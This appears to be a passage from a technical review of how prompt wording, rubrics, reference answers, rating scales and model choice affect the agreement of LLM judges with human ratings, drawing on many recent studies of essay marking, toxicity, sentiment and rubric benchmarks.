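On news summaries, current judges also seem to gain little from detail. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) averaged the scores of five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on one of the datasets from the 2024 study. Kendall's tau with expert ratings was 0.501 with the raters' guidelines, 0.501 with a model's rewrite of those guidelines, and 0.506 with the prompts from G-Eval, which list evaluation steps. None of these prompts gave only a criterion's name, so this only partly repeats the earlier test.

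### A score that takes no instruction

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. For a response $a$ of $n$ tokens to a task $x$, it is

$$\text{PPL}(a \mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(a_i \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Low perplexity counts as high quality. The formula doesn't include the criterion being judged, so a story gets the same score for fluency as for surprise.

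Even so, perplexity matched human judgements about as well as a short, generic prompt did. Averaged over the four open models in the table, the correlation with people was 0.299 for perplexity, 0.285 for the generic prompt and 0.341 for the full rubric. On criteria about how a text is presented, Murugadoss and colleagues report correlations of 0.51 for perplexity and 0.44 for prompting.

That last comparison depends heavily on perplexity's correlation of exactly 1.000 for harmlessness, which is hardly possible unless there were very few items. Without harmlessness, perplexity's average over the content criteria that the paper lists individually falls from 0.55 to 0.47, against 0.45 for a prompt that names the criterion. Most of the remaining advantage comes from readability (0.73 against 0.33).

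Murugadoss and colleagues suspect that judges' scores partly reflect how closely a text resembles the good writing in their training data, regardless of the prompt. The results are consistent with this but don't prove it. Human ratings on different criteria tend to rise and fall together, so a single measure of general quality can correlate with many of them. A fluency rubric would also add little for a judge that followed instructions perfectly if it could already assess fluency without one.

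### Do judges follow the criteria?

A criterion that contradicts the judge's habits can distinguish between these explanations. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for medical chatbot answers without changing the answers. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 17% of cases for one chatbot's answers and 32% for another's.

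The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model. When the researchers kept the criterion but replaced an answer written to satisfy it with one written to violate it, the judge changed its verdict in only 38% of pairs. It did badly on both kinds of change, so it may simply be weak. Another small model wrote the reversed criteria and the paired answers, so some of the reversals may also have been faulty.

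In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) removed the need for reading comprehension by giving judges only a list of which of two responses had won each of five criteria. The instruction allowed a winner only if one response was ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none. If each response was ahead on at least one criterion, the judge had to answer "undetermined". The instruction expressly forbade counting criteria.

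Six open models, answering without reasoning, got every case without a conflict right. On the 1,345 conflicts, they named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. In the 577 cases where a model picked the same response in both orders, it always picked the one that had won more criteria. The models evidently counted criteria by default, and explicitly banning this did not fully stop them. In a similar test with reasoning, three models broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements.

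Real text is harder. The reasoning model GPT-6.1 Sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 tests where four human raters agreed that the two responses were in conflict, although the prompt contained the same kind of rule. Its scores on the individual criteria may have differed from the raters' and shown no conflict.

### Criteria written for one question

A general rubric can't list everything that a particular question requires. BIGGEN-Bench, a test of chatbots, therefore has hand-written criteria and a reference answer for each task. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, removed these parts of the prompt in turn and measured the correlation with human scores:

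| Prompt contains | GPT-4o, reasons first | GPT-4o, score only | Llama 3.1 70B, reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.664 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.641 | 0.581 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.570 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.422 | 0.346 |

The criteria raised GPT-4o's correlation by 0.15 when it had no reference answer. Murugadoss and colleagues also used no reference answers, but found an average gain of only 0.05 from the generic prompt to the full rubric. The most likely reason for the difference is that criteria for a single task contain information the judge can't supply from general knowledge.

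However, describing only scores 1 and 5 worked at least as well as describing all five. Agreement between repeated runs also did not reveal the effect of missing criteria. When both the criteria and the reference were removed, GPT-4o's alpha across five runs barely changed, from 0.91 to 0.90, but its correlation with people fell from 0.67 to 0.49.

The largest effect comes from *RubricBench*, by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026). Its 1,147 pairs of responses each come with a short list of yes/no requirements, which experts wrote from the question alone, without seeing the responses. The judges picked the better response with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, or with the experts' rubric:

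| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

These gains show that judges respond to their instructions. They are also much larger than a developer should expect on ordinary material, because Zhang and colleagues favoured pairs that mislead judges, such as those in which the worse response is longer or better formatted. The "no rubric" judges also had to answer without reasoning, so the gains may not come from the rubrics alone. The comparison between the judges' own rubrics and the experts' is cleaner because the procedure is otherwise the same, and the gap is 22 to 28 points.

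Having a model write more criteria doesn't close the gap with expert rubrics. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy stayed at about 57% as it generated more rubrics for itself, but rose from 75% to 85% when it was given eight expert requirements instead of two. Other methods of generating rubrics don't yet match experts either. Across four benchmarks, scores from the rubrics in *Rubricon* (2026) had an average Spearman's rho of 0.43 with scores from expert rubrics. In *RubricRAG* (2026), showing the model existing rubrics for similar questions brought its rubrics closer to human-written ones than the other methods tested did.

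Even with a good rubric, a judge can still struggle to make fine distinctions. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 72B mark school science answers, giving it the question, a reference answer and grading guidelines. Its kappa with the human grades was 0.51 for two labels (correct or incorrect) and 0.34 for five. The judge often confused "correct" with "partially correct" and gave partial credit for irrelevant answers. They didn't run the judge without the guidelines, so the results neither support nor contradict the 2024 result.

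### Reference answers

A reference answer lets the judge compare two texts instead of working out the solution itself, which should matter most when the judge couldn't solve the task. Murugadoss and colleagues tested logical correctness without references. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.68 with people's, compared with 0.34 for Llama 3 70B and 0.33 for Phi-3, which both gave high scores to many wrong solutions.

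The results of Yamauchi and colleagues fit this explanation. Adding a reference answer to the criteria improved GPT-4o's correlation by 0.03 and the weaker Llama's by 0.06. With no criteria in the prompt, the gains were 0.10 and 0.21, probably because the reference answer also hints at what the task requires. On open-ended tasks, the judge may mark down a good answer for differing from the reference, but these averages show no sign that this harm outweighed the benefit.

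### Scored examples

Examples show the judge where people draw the line between scores, which is hard to put into words. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested this on school essays. For each of three essay tasks, the study added background information and three scored essays (one good, one middling and one poor) to prompts for rating qualities such as organisation and word choice.

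GPT-4o's average tau with people over the 13 ratings rose from 0.55 to 0.60, while Llama 3.1 70B's stayed at 0.60. The examples may therefore have taught GPT-4o to do something Llama already did, although the added background could explain part of the gain.

More examples didn't reliably improve agreement with people. The original guidelines for rating an essay as a whole contain between 10 and 18 examples. When Huynh and colleagues cut these to three, GPT-4o's tau fell from 0.44 to 0.39 on one task and from 0.70 to 0.69 on another, but rose from 0.63 to 0.64 on the third. The examples for the first two tasks came with explanations of their scores, and those for the third did not, so the explanations may have been what helped.

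An example has to resemble what the judge will score. In a study by Huynh and colleagues, each chatbot answer had its own list of yes/no requirements, so the examples could only come from other requests. Adding them hardly changed tau for GPT-4o (0.46 to 0.47) and lowered it slightly for Llama (0.45 to 0.43).

### Reasoning before the score

A judge that writes out its reasoning can check the criteria one by one, or work through a calculation, before giving a score. Whether this helps depends on how much the prompt leaves the judge to work out. In tests by Yamauchi and colleagues, reasoning improved GPT-4o's correlation by 0.065 when the prompt had neither criteria nor a reference answer, but by only 0.002 when it had both.

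Small models gain more from reasoning. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared Qwen 3 models of up to 4 billion parameters with their reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning raised accuracy on RewardBench by about 10 percentage points, while adding examples to the non-reasoning models' prompts took more compute and gave only modest gains. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that without written reasoning, weaker judges became much less consistent on hard comparisons, while a few of the strongest held steady or improved. That study measured consistency rather than agreement with people.

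Most current judges do some reasoning by default, so developers now choose how much to allow. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) repeated its tests of GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at high reasoning effort, and none of its main conclusions changed.

A judge's reasoning can be right even when its verdict is wrong. One medical criterion in Han and Kim's study is met only if the response does *not* ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response consisting only of questions failed the criterion, then marked it as met. Rewriting the criterion in positive terms would probably help more here than asking for a longer explanation.

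### Missing criteria and extra criteria

Adding criteria to a prompt can improve or reduce the match with people, depending on whether the raters used them. Suppose that raters add up their scores on $m$ criteria and a judge adds up its scores on $k$ criteria, of which $c$ are the same. If the criteria are independent and equally variable, and the judge scores the shared ones exactly as people do, the correlation is

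$$r = \frac{c}{\sqrt{m\,k}}$$

Suppose people score responses on four independent, equally weighted criteria. A judge that considers only two of them would have a correlation of 2/√8, or 0.71, with the human scores. A judge that considers all four plus four irrelevant ones would have a correlation of 4/√32, which is also 0.71. Real criteria overlap, so the losses are usually smaller, but a thorough prompt can lower agreement as much as a vague one.

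Judges that write their own rubrics include criteria that experts leave out and miss criteria that experts require. When Zhang and colleagues compared five rubric-writing methods with experts' lists, between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing the experts had written, and the methods missed between 46% and 74% of the experts' requirements. One user asked what savings 120,000 would produce over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The experts wanted the response to ask for the rate, but the generated rubric covered the arithmetic, so the judge preferred a response that had assumed 3%.

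Human-written rubrics can also fail to match the human ratings that a judge is compared with. The essays that Huynh and colleagues used have two sets of human ratings. One set includes a score for "conventions" such as spelling, while the guidelines for the other tell raters to disregard conventions. A judge prompted with the first set's rubric would penalise spelling mistakes that raters for the second set were told to ignore.

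Long lists of criteria cause a further problem when the judge applies them all at once. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the verdict on one criterion can shift with the other criteria in the prompt, even for the same response. In the chatbot test by Huynh and colleagues, GPT-4o's tau with people was 0.17 when it answered all the yes/no questions together and 0.46 when it answered them separately. Answering them together made it much more likely to say "yes". For essay ratings, separating the criteria made almost no difference on average for GPT-4o.

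Clearer wording can also lead judges to agree on the wrong reading. Han and Kim had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite clauses on which their five judges disagreed, without using any human ratings. On the news summaries, alpha among the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65, while tau with the experts went from 0.50 to 0.49, a change well within the margin of error. Disagreement among judges can reveal ambiguous clauses, but only the raters or their guidelines can show which reading is right.

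Some of the raters' standards may never have been written down. In seven datasets with graded criteria, Rao and Callison-Burch found that LLM judges given identical criteria agreed more with one another than with people. For chatbot answers, the average weighted kappa, which counts large differences more heavily than small ones, was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and people. The judges also gave lower scores than people on average in six of the seven datasets, perhaps because the raters had unwritten habits, such as overlooking small slips. However, the judges read the researchers' versions of the rubrics, while the raters had worked from the original instructions, so the two groups may have applied slightly different criteria.

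Even with correct criteria, a judge must decide how much weight to give each one. In one *RubricBench* case, the experts required a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback. The judge noted that both responses failed the quarterback requirement, then chose the one that met more of the listed requirements. Pan and colleagues found the same tendency to count requirements. A prompt can prevent some of these errors by stating which requirements are essential and what to do when criteria conflict, if the raters followed the same rule.

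### Rewriting one vague criterion

One of the story datasets that Murugadoss and colleagues used has human ratings for "logicality". A developer who knows only the name might write:

> Rate the logicality of this story from 1 to 5.

Take a story in which a woman's toaster becomes her landlord, demands rent in crumbs, and evicts her when she switches to cereal. Each event follows from the one before, so a judge could reasonably give it a 4. But the raters' guidelines define logicality as how far a story obeys common sense, and reserve the lowest score for stories full of absurdities. A rater following them would probably give it a 1 or a 2. A prompt that matches the guidelines would be closer to this:

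> Rate how far this story obeys common sense.
> 1: It is absurd throughout.
> 2: It is mostly absurd, but one or two things make sense.
> 3: It makes rough sense.
> 4: It makes sense apart from one or two things.
> 5: Everything in it agrees with common sense.

The new prompt leaves out plot structure and believable motives, which are sensible things to want in a story, because the guidelines for this score don't mention them. It also leaves out the phrase "common sense about the real world", which seems harmless but would settle whether a dragon in a fairy tale counts as absurd. The guidelines leave that to each rater. The developer should check how the raters scored the fairy tales before adding the phrase.

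## How large is the prompt's effect beside the model's and the task's?

A developer who is unhappy with a judge can rewrite its prompt, change its rating scale or switch to another model. Finding out which of these matters most requires an experiment that varies them together. Suppose two models mark the same essays with two prompts, and their average errors, in marks, are as follows:

| | Short prompt | Prompt with rubric |
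|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 8 |
| Model B | 9 | 7 |

The rubric's effect depends on the model, which statisticians call an interaction. The rubric hurts with model A and helps with model B, and averaged over both models, the two prompts do equally well. Only a crossed design, which tries every prompt with every model, can show this. A team that tests one model sees only the harm or only the benefit.

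Scores can be broken down in the same way. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, treats a score as a sum of separate effects. For response $i$, prompt $p$ and model $m$, it is

$$X_{ipm} = \mu + \nu_i + \nu_p + \nu_m + \nu_{ip} + \nu_{im} + \nu_{pm} + \nu_{ipm} + e$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average score and $\nu_i$ is the quality of the response. The terms $\nu_p$ and $\nu_m$ are how much the prompt and the model raise or lower scores across all responses, which changes signed bias but not the ranking of responses. The terms $\nu_{ip}$ and $\nu_{im}$ do change the ranking, because they are the prompt's and the model's effects on particular responses. The term $\nu_{pm}$ covers prompts that raise one model's scores and lower another's, $\nu_{ipm}$ covers effects specific to a combination of response, prompt and model, and $e$ is noise between runs.

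Running one prompt on one model repeatedly measures only the random variation between runs. In Kishore's worked example, which uses simulated ratings, repeated runs have an alpha of 0.93, but scores from two different prompts and models would have a correlation of only about 0.74.

When models score real texts, the choice of model can have a very large effect. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), differences between the texts account for only 34% of the variation in seven models' scores. Another 33% comes from some models scoring consistently higher than others, and 32% from differences between models that vary from text to text.

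### Ten models, three prompts and four scales

Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested every combination of ten reasoning models (including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3), three levels of prompt detail and four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1, and 0 to 100). This gave 120 judges for each of two tasks, rating the sentiment of 501 sentences and the toxicity of 521. People had rated the sentences from 1 to 7, with ten raters per sentence for sentiment and 15 for toxicity. The researchers converted all the judges' scores to that scale.

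Most judges' average scores were close to people's. The absolute difference between the two averaged 0.11 points and ranged from 0.00 to 0.76. Only 7% of the judges were off by more than 0.3 points.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured the effect of each choice by comparing judges that differed only in that choice and calculating the difference between their biases. The table gives the average and largest differences, in points on the seven-point scale.

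| What differs | Sentiment: average | Sentiment: largest | Toxicity: average | Toxicity: largest | Toxicity without −3 to 3: average | Toxicity without −3 to 3: largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Prompt detail | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Model | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

Averaged over both tasks, the scale had an effect of 0.13 points, the model 0.11 and prompt detail 0.10. These effects are small, but two toxicity judges that differed only in their scale were 0.93 points apart.

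The −3 to 3 scale accounted for most of the effect that the choice of scale had on toxicity. Judges that used it over-rated toxicity by 0.31 points on average, probably because they treated 0 as "neutral" or "not toxic", although it is the middle of the scale. A harmless sentence should get −3, which converts to 1, but a 0 converts to 4. Making this mistake on one sentence in ten would produce a bias of 0.3. Longer prompts reduced the problem.

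*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) found the same effect when five models rated real online comments. When decimals were allowed, models put 47% to 52% of comments in the top third of scales centred on zero, but 12% to 22% in the top third of scales without negative numbers. Sentiment has a real midpoint between two opposites, so centring a sentiment scale on zero does less harm.

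### The task matters more than the settings

The judges' mean absolute error was 0.37 points for sentiment and 0.61 for toxicity. Each design choice changed the error by an average of 0.04 to 0.12 points, at most half the 0.24-point gap between the two tasks. People also disagree more about toxicity, which limits how closely any judge can match their ratings and explains part of the gap.

The prompt's effect depends on the task. For sentiment, alpha with the human ratings was 0.96 at every level of prompt detail. For toxicity, it rose from 0.910 with the shortest prompt to 0.941 with the longest. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* also found that sensitivity to wording was higher for judging images than for judging text.

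Jo and colleagues measured how much scores moved when one feature of the scale changed, such as its range or whether it included negative numbers. For toxicity, 29% to 40% of texts moved to a different third of the scale, depending on the feature, compared with 8% to 10% for sentiment. The task explained 59% of the differences in this measure, the model 1%, and the choice between a plain prompt and a rubric less than 0.1%. All five models were therefore about equally sensitive to the scale, and a rubric didn't make them less so, though the models may still have given different scores.

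The name of a task is a poor guide to how well a judge will do on it. In Jo and colleagues' data, Spearman's rho with human labels was 0.87 to 0.95 for sentiment but only 0.24 to 0.38 for toxicity, far lower than Vaugrante and Hagendorff's alphas would suggest. The two studies used different measures and different material. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had the language model Grok 4.1 write sentences at set levels of toxicity, which are easier to tell apart than ordinary comments. Jo and colleagues used labels that record the share of people who called a comment toxic, which is not quite the same as how toxic it is. An alpha above 0.9 on machine-written sentences is therefore weak evidence of how well a judge would do on real comments.

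### Is the model the main source of variation?

Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that the model matters more than the prompt, but their figures for ratings only partly support this. The model had the largest average effect on bias for sentiment, and for toxicity once the −3 to 3 scale was excluded, but its effect was only 0.02 or 0.03 points larger than that of prompt detail. For the error on individual sentences, the model mattered less than the rating scale in both tasks.

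They also report that changing the model reversed the direction of the bias in 83% of cases, compared with 38% to 53% for changing the scale or the prompt detail. They describe these figures as shares of pairs of judges, but at most 25 of the 45 pairs among ten models (56%) can have opposite biases. The 83% would fit a count of groups instead, if the ten models included some that rated too high and some that rated too low in 10 of the 12 combinations of prompt and scale. A group of ten is more likely to include both kinds than a group of three prompts or four scales, so the comparison exaggerates the model's role.

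The researchers ranked the ten models by alpha under each of the 12 combinations of prompt and scale. Five different models came first at least once for sentiment, and six did for toxicity. GLM-5.3 came first in four toxicity rankings and ninth in two. Claude Haiku 4.5 was in the top three for sentiment on the seven-point scales but between eighth and tenth on the 0 to 100 scale. The standard deviation of a model's rank was about 2.2 places, compared with about 2.9 if the rankings had been random.

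Vaugrante and Hagendorff take this as evidence that a comparison using one prompt and one scale may reflect the design more than the models. The warning is fair, but the models were also nearly tied. The ten alphas were all close to 0.96, so tiny differences were enough to reorder them, and a developer who picked the "wrong" model would have lost very little.

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) reports a larger crossed experiment on nine prompting strategies, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or giving the instructions in the language of the text. Four open models rated texts in 27 languages, producing over a million scores. The model accounted for 8.7% of the variation in scores, the strategy for 1.2%, and the interaction between them for 5.6%. A strategy that raised one model's scores often lowered another's, so its average effect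 was small even though its effect on a given model could be large.

Those percentages describe the level of the scores. For agreement with people, the model's effect was not so much larger than the prompt's. Mehrabi and colleagues report each judge's Spearman correlation with human ratings of translations involving African languages. Across four of the prompting strategies, changing the strategy moved a given model's correlation by 0.12 to 0.19, while changing the model under a given strategy moved it by 0.06 to 0.24. Of the four strategies, instructions in the language of the text gave Gemma 3 its highest correlation (0.46) and Aya Expanse its lowest (0.22).

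These strategies differ far more than ordinary rewordings do; one translates the text into English before judging it. When prompts differ less, the model usually matters more. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) compares 58 prompts on six models, and most prompts gave similar correlations with the reference scores for a given model.

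### Equally accurate, differently lenient

Two judges can be equally accurate even if one errs mostly by accepting wrong answers and the other by rejecting right ones. If half of the answers are right, a judge that accepts 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones is 87.5% accurate, and so is a judge that accepts 80% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones.

Signal-detection theory, a method from the study of perception, separates the ability to tell right from wrong from the willingness to accept. With $H$ for the share of right answers accepted and $F$ for the share of wrong answers accepted, the formulas, as given in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), are

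$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac12\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Both judges have a $d'$ of 2.49, so they are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The first has a $c$ of −0.40, which is lenient, and the second has a $c$ of +0.40, which is strict.

In their second experiment, Vaugrante and Hagendorff found large differences in accuracy between judges. Each of the 60 judges was one of ten models, run with one of three levels of prompt detail and one of two levels of reasoning effort. The judges decided whether Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 very hard questions were correct, and the prompt gave them the correct answer for comparison. Their accuracy averaged 96.5% and ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%.

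Leniency here means the share of a judge's errors that are false positives, or wrong answers accepted as right. It fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest. The error counts, from 12,000 verdicts at each level of detail, show where the change came from:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 96.6% | 330 | 76 | 81.3% |
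| Middle | 96.8% | 283 | 103 | 73.3% |
| Longest | 96.0% | 249 | 226 | 52.4% |

The longest prompt prevented 81 false positives but added 150 false rejections. Judges may have become stricter because this prompt instructs them to treat a whole response as wrong if it contains one critical error, even if the final answer looks plausible.

The choice of model mattered even more. On average, two judges that differed only in their model were 1.2 percentage points apart in accuracy and 23 points apart in leniency. Of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors, 97% were cases where it accepted a wrong answer, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Lowering the reasoning effort from the default level to the low one barely changed accuracy (96.5% to 96.4%) or leniency (69% to 67%).

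The accuracy figures are partly circular. For 553 of the 600 answers, the researchers treated the judges' own majority verdict as correct because at least 90% of the judges agreed. On the 429 answers where all 60 agreed, every judge is right by definition. Average accuracy could not have fallen below 90%, however bad the judges were. The judges had the reference answers, so the majority was probably right nearly every time. But a strict judge that found a real mistake the others had missed would be counted as wrong. Of the 150 additional false rejections, 125 were on answers where nearly all the judges agreed.

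People settled the other 47 answers by hand. The judges' average accuracy on these was only 64%. The longest prompt still made judges stricter, but their accuracy was slightly higher with it than with the shortest prompt (66% against 62%). The evidence that detail makes judges stricter is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them less accurate.

When leniency is measured as a share of errors, it also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. If 90% of the answers are wrong, a judge that errs at the same rate on right and wrong answers has a leniency of 90%. Reporting the two error rates separately avoids this problem.

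Models differ in similar ways on other judging tasks. *OSReward* (2026) tested how well models judge whether a software agent has finished a task on a computer. Many of the models accepted almost every attempt, including failed ones, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku caught more of the failures but rejected more of the successes.

Researchers can also change a judge's leniency deliberately through the prompt. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that making the threshold in a safety rubric more lenient flipped between 32% and 71% of verdicts, depending on the model. Over 99% of the flips were from "unsafe" to "safe", as intended.

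### Twenty-seven prompts for marking essays

Essay marking gives a clearer example of a prompt that suits one model and not another. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, used 761 psychology assignments from three British universities, marked by staff from 0 to 100. They varied three parts of the prompt, with three versions of each:

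- The prompt contained no rubric, a short description of the grade boundaries, or the university's full rubric.
- It gave no information about the usual spread of grades, gave that spread, or added a warning that language models bunch their marks in the middle.
- It asked for a mark directly, for an assessment of each criterion first, or for a grade band first and then a mark within it.

Three models marked 153 of the assignments with all 27 prompts. The researchers measured the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error and gives large errors more weight.

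| Model | Error with best prompt | Error with worst prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.6 | 11.9 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8 | 9.5 | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.5 | 11.7 | 1.2 |

Gemini had the lowest error of the three models with its best prompt and the highest with its worst. Giving every assignment the average mark would have produced an error of about 10. Claude had a higher error than that with every prompt, mainly because its marks were too low. In later tests, however, it ranked the assignments at least as well as the other two models at two of the universities.

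The full rubric increased Gemini's mean absolute error by 1.26 marks but hardly affected the other two models. Telling the models the usual spread of grades reduced the error by almost half a mark for Claude and Gemini. It didn't improve GPT's accuracy, and it lowered GPT's marks, which were already too low, by another 0.9. The warning about bunched marks helped none of the models and made Claude slightly worse. The interaction between model and rubric was larger than the rubric's average effect, as was the interaction between model and scoring method.

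An earlier poster by Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, made the prompt's effect look larger. It reported a gap of about 4 to 5 marks between the best and worst configurations for each university, but those configurations used different models as well as different prompts. At one university, for example, the best configuration used Gemini and the worst used Claude. The poster also attributes 57% of the variation between Gemini's prompts to the rubric, and 35% of the variation between GPT's prompts to the scoring method. However, GPT's best and worst prompts were only 0.7 marks apart, and in the later paper the scoring method's effect on GPT is no longer statistically significant.

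The researchers then chose one prompt for each model and tested it on the remaining 608 assignments. Agreement with the human marks varied more between universities than between models. GPT's weighted kappa was 0.61 at Cambridge and 0.28 at Manchester Metropolitan University, while the three models were never more than 0.13 apart at the same university. Each assignment had only one official mark, so some of the difference between universities may come from less consistent human marking.

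The best prompts also differed between universities. Overall, Gemini did best without a rubric, but on the Cambridge assignments it did best with the full rubric. These differences are weaker evidence than those between models, because there were only 27 assignments from Cambridge and 32 from Nottingham, and chance could easily change the ranking of 27 prompts on so few assignments.

### Moving a prompt to a new model

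Both studies suggest that how well a prompt works with one model is a poor guide to how well it will work with another. Assuming otherwise matters little for an easy rating task such as sentiment, where changing the model shifted the average score by only 0.08 points in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's data. It can matter much more for essay marking. A university that had tested its full rubric with GPT or Claude would have found it harmless, but using the same prompt with Gemini would have made its marking less accurate by more than a mark.

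For almost all pairs of models in the test of 58 prompts, the prompts that worked best for one model were only weakly related to those that worked best for the other. A model's general quality seems to carry over better. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports that models ranked in largely the same order across its essay datasets, and that longer rubrics often helped when the judge gave a single overall score but not when it scored separate traits.

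After changing models, a developer should therefore test the old prompt against a few alternatives, including a much shorter one. Accuracy alone won't reveal every problem. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's second experiment, replacing GPT-5.6 Terra with Gemini 3.7 Flash would have lowered accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points but more than tripled the number of wrong answers accepted, from 65 to 208 in 3,600 verdicts. If the judge decides which answers go into a training set, that increase matters far more than the change in accuracy suggests.

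## Why is agreement sometimes weak or negative?

No fixed level separates a weak correlation from a strong one. In 13 health studies that *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* examined, correlations between judges and medical experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. A judge that falls well below that range on similar work may be bad at the task. But the problem may also be the prompt, the human ratings or how the correlation was calculated, and then a better model won't help.

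Random noise and a narrow range of response quality pull a correlation towards zero, but they make it negative only by chance in a small sample. A negative correlation that persists over hundreds of responses has some other cause, such as a reversed scale, a judge that gives higher scores for something people dislike, or an analysis that combines groups that should be analysed separately.

### Reversed scales and inverted questions

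Agreement can be negative because the judge's scale runs in the opposite direction to the human one. This can happen when a prompt asks for a rank (where 1 is best), a number of errors or a level of harm, and researchers treat high numbers as good. Suppose people rate the quality of four responses 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge ranks them 4, 3, 2 and 1. Pearson's r is −1, even though the judge and the people agree on the order of the responses. Subtracting each of the judge's ranks from 5 changes the correlation to +1.

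Bellibatlu and colleagues made a similar mistake in the first version of *JudgeSense*, which they later withdrew. One instruction for judging factual accuracy asked whether a response contained errors, so "no" meant the response was accurate, while in the other instructions "yes" did. The benchmark therefore counted a disagreement when a judge correctly answered "yes" under one wording and "no" under the other. The researchers noticed that nearly the same share of verdicts flipped for every judge. Judges differ in ability, so a rate that barely varies between them is probably caused by the test.

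Accuracy far below chance usually means that somebody has reversed the labels. In a comparison with human labels, this mistake would make a judge with 95% accuracy look like one with 5%. Guessing between two equally common answers gives about 50%, so guessing alone can't explain a result that low.

Reversing the scores corrects for a reversed scale but may not correct for an inverted question. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (2026) describes a judge that answers "yes" both to a statement and to its negation, so reversing the second answer would make it contradict the first. It is safer to word the judge's question in the same direction as the human raters' question. If people were asked about the "greatest" and the model about the "worst", as in the reward-model comparison described earlier, a negative correlation may be correct.

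### When the judge and the raters apply different criteria

A judge can apply a different criterion from the human raters even when both have the same written instructions. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of making a language model bring a chosen topic, such as carrots, into whatever it writes. The judge, OLMo 2 32B, scored the texts from 0 to 2 on several criteria, and the researchers scored 1,200 texts using the same instructions. Weighted kappa between the judge and the researchers was 0.78 for bringing in the topic and 0.62 for fluency, but only 0.46 for following the prompt.

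In nearly half of the disagreements about following the prompt (176 of 371), the human rater gave a 1 and the judge gave a 2. In one such case, the prompt was "Explain a belief", and the text defined the word "belief" instead of explaining a particular belief. The judge accepted this as an explanation, but the researchers considered it only weakly related to the request.

Both readings are defensible, so the low kappa doesn't show that the judge is incompetent. Random errors would have been split more evenly between scores that were too high and too low. Macocco and colleagues report that agreement is close to that on the other criteria after accounting for this mismatch, although they identified the pattern only after seeing the disagreements. On 30 texts that they all scored, the researchers' average kappa with one another was 0.82 across the criteria. They were working on the same project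 and may have shared an unwritten understanding. A sentence in the prompt about how to score mere definitions would probably have removed many of the disagreements.

In other studies, the judge model and the human raters use different written criteria. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), five models each explained in one sentence what speakers meant in interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the sentences using ready-made metrics from Amazon's Bedrock service, including "faithfulness", which penalises information that the source doesn't support. Trained human raters scored 60 of the sentences for how well they captured the speaker's intended meaning, how much nuance they preserved, and how coherent they were.

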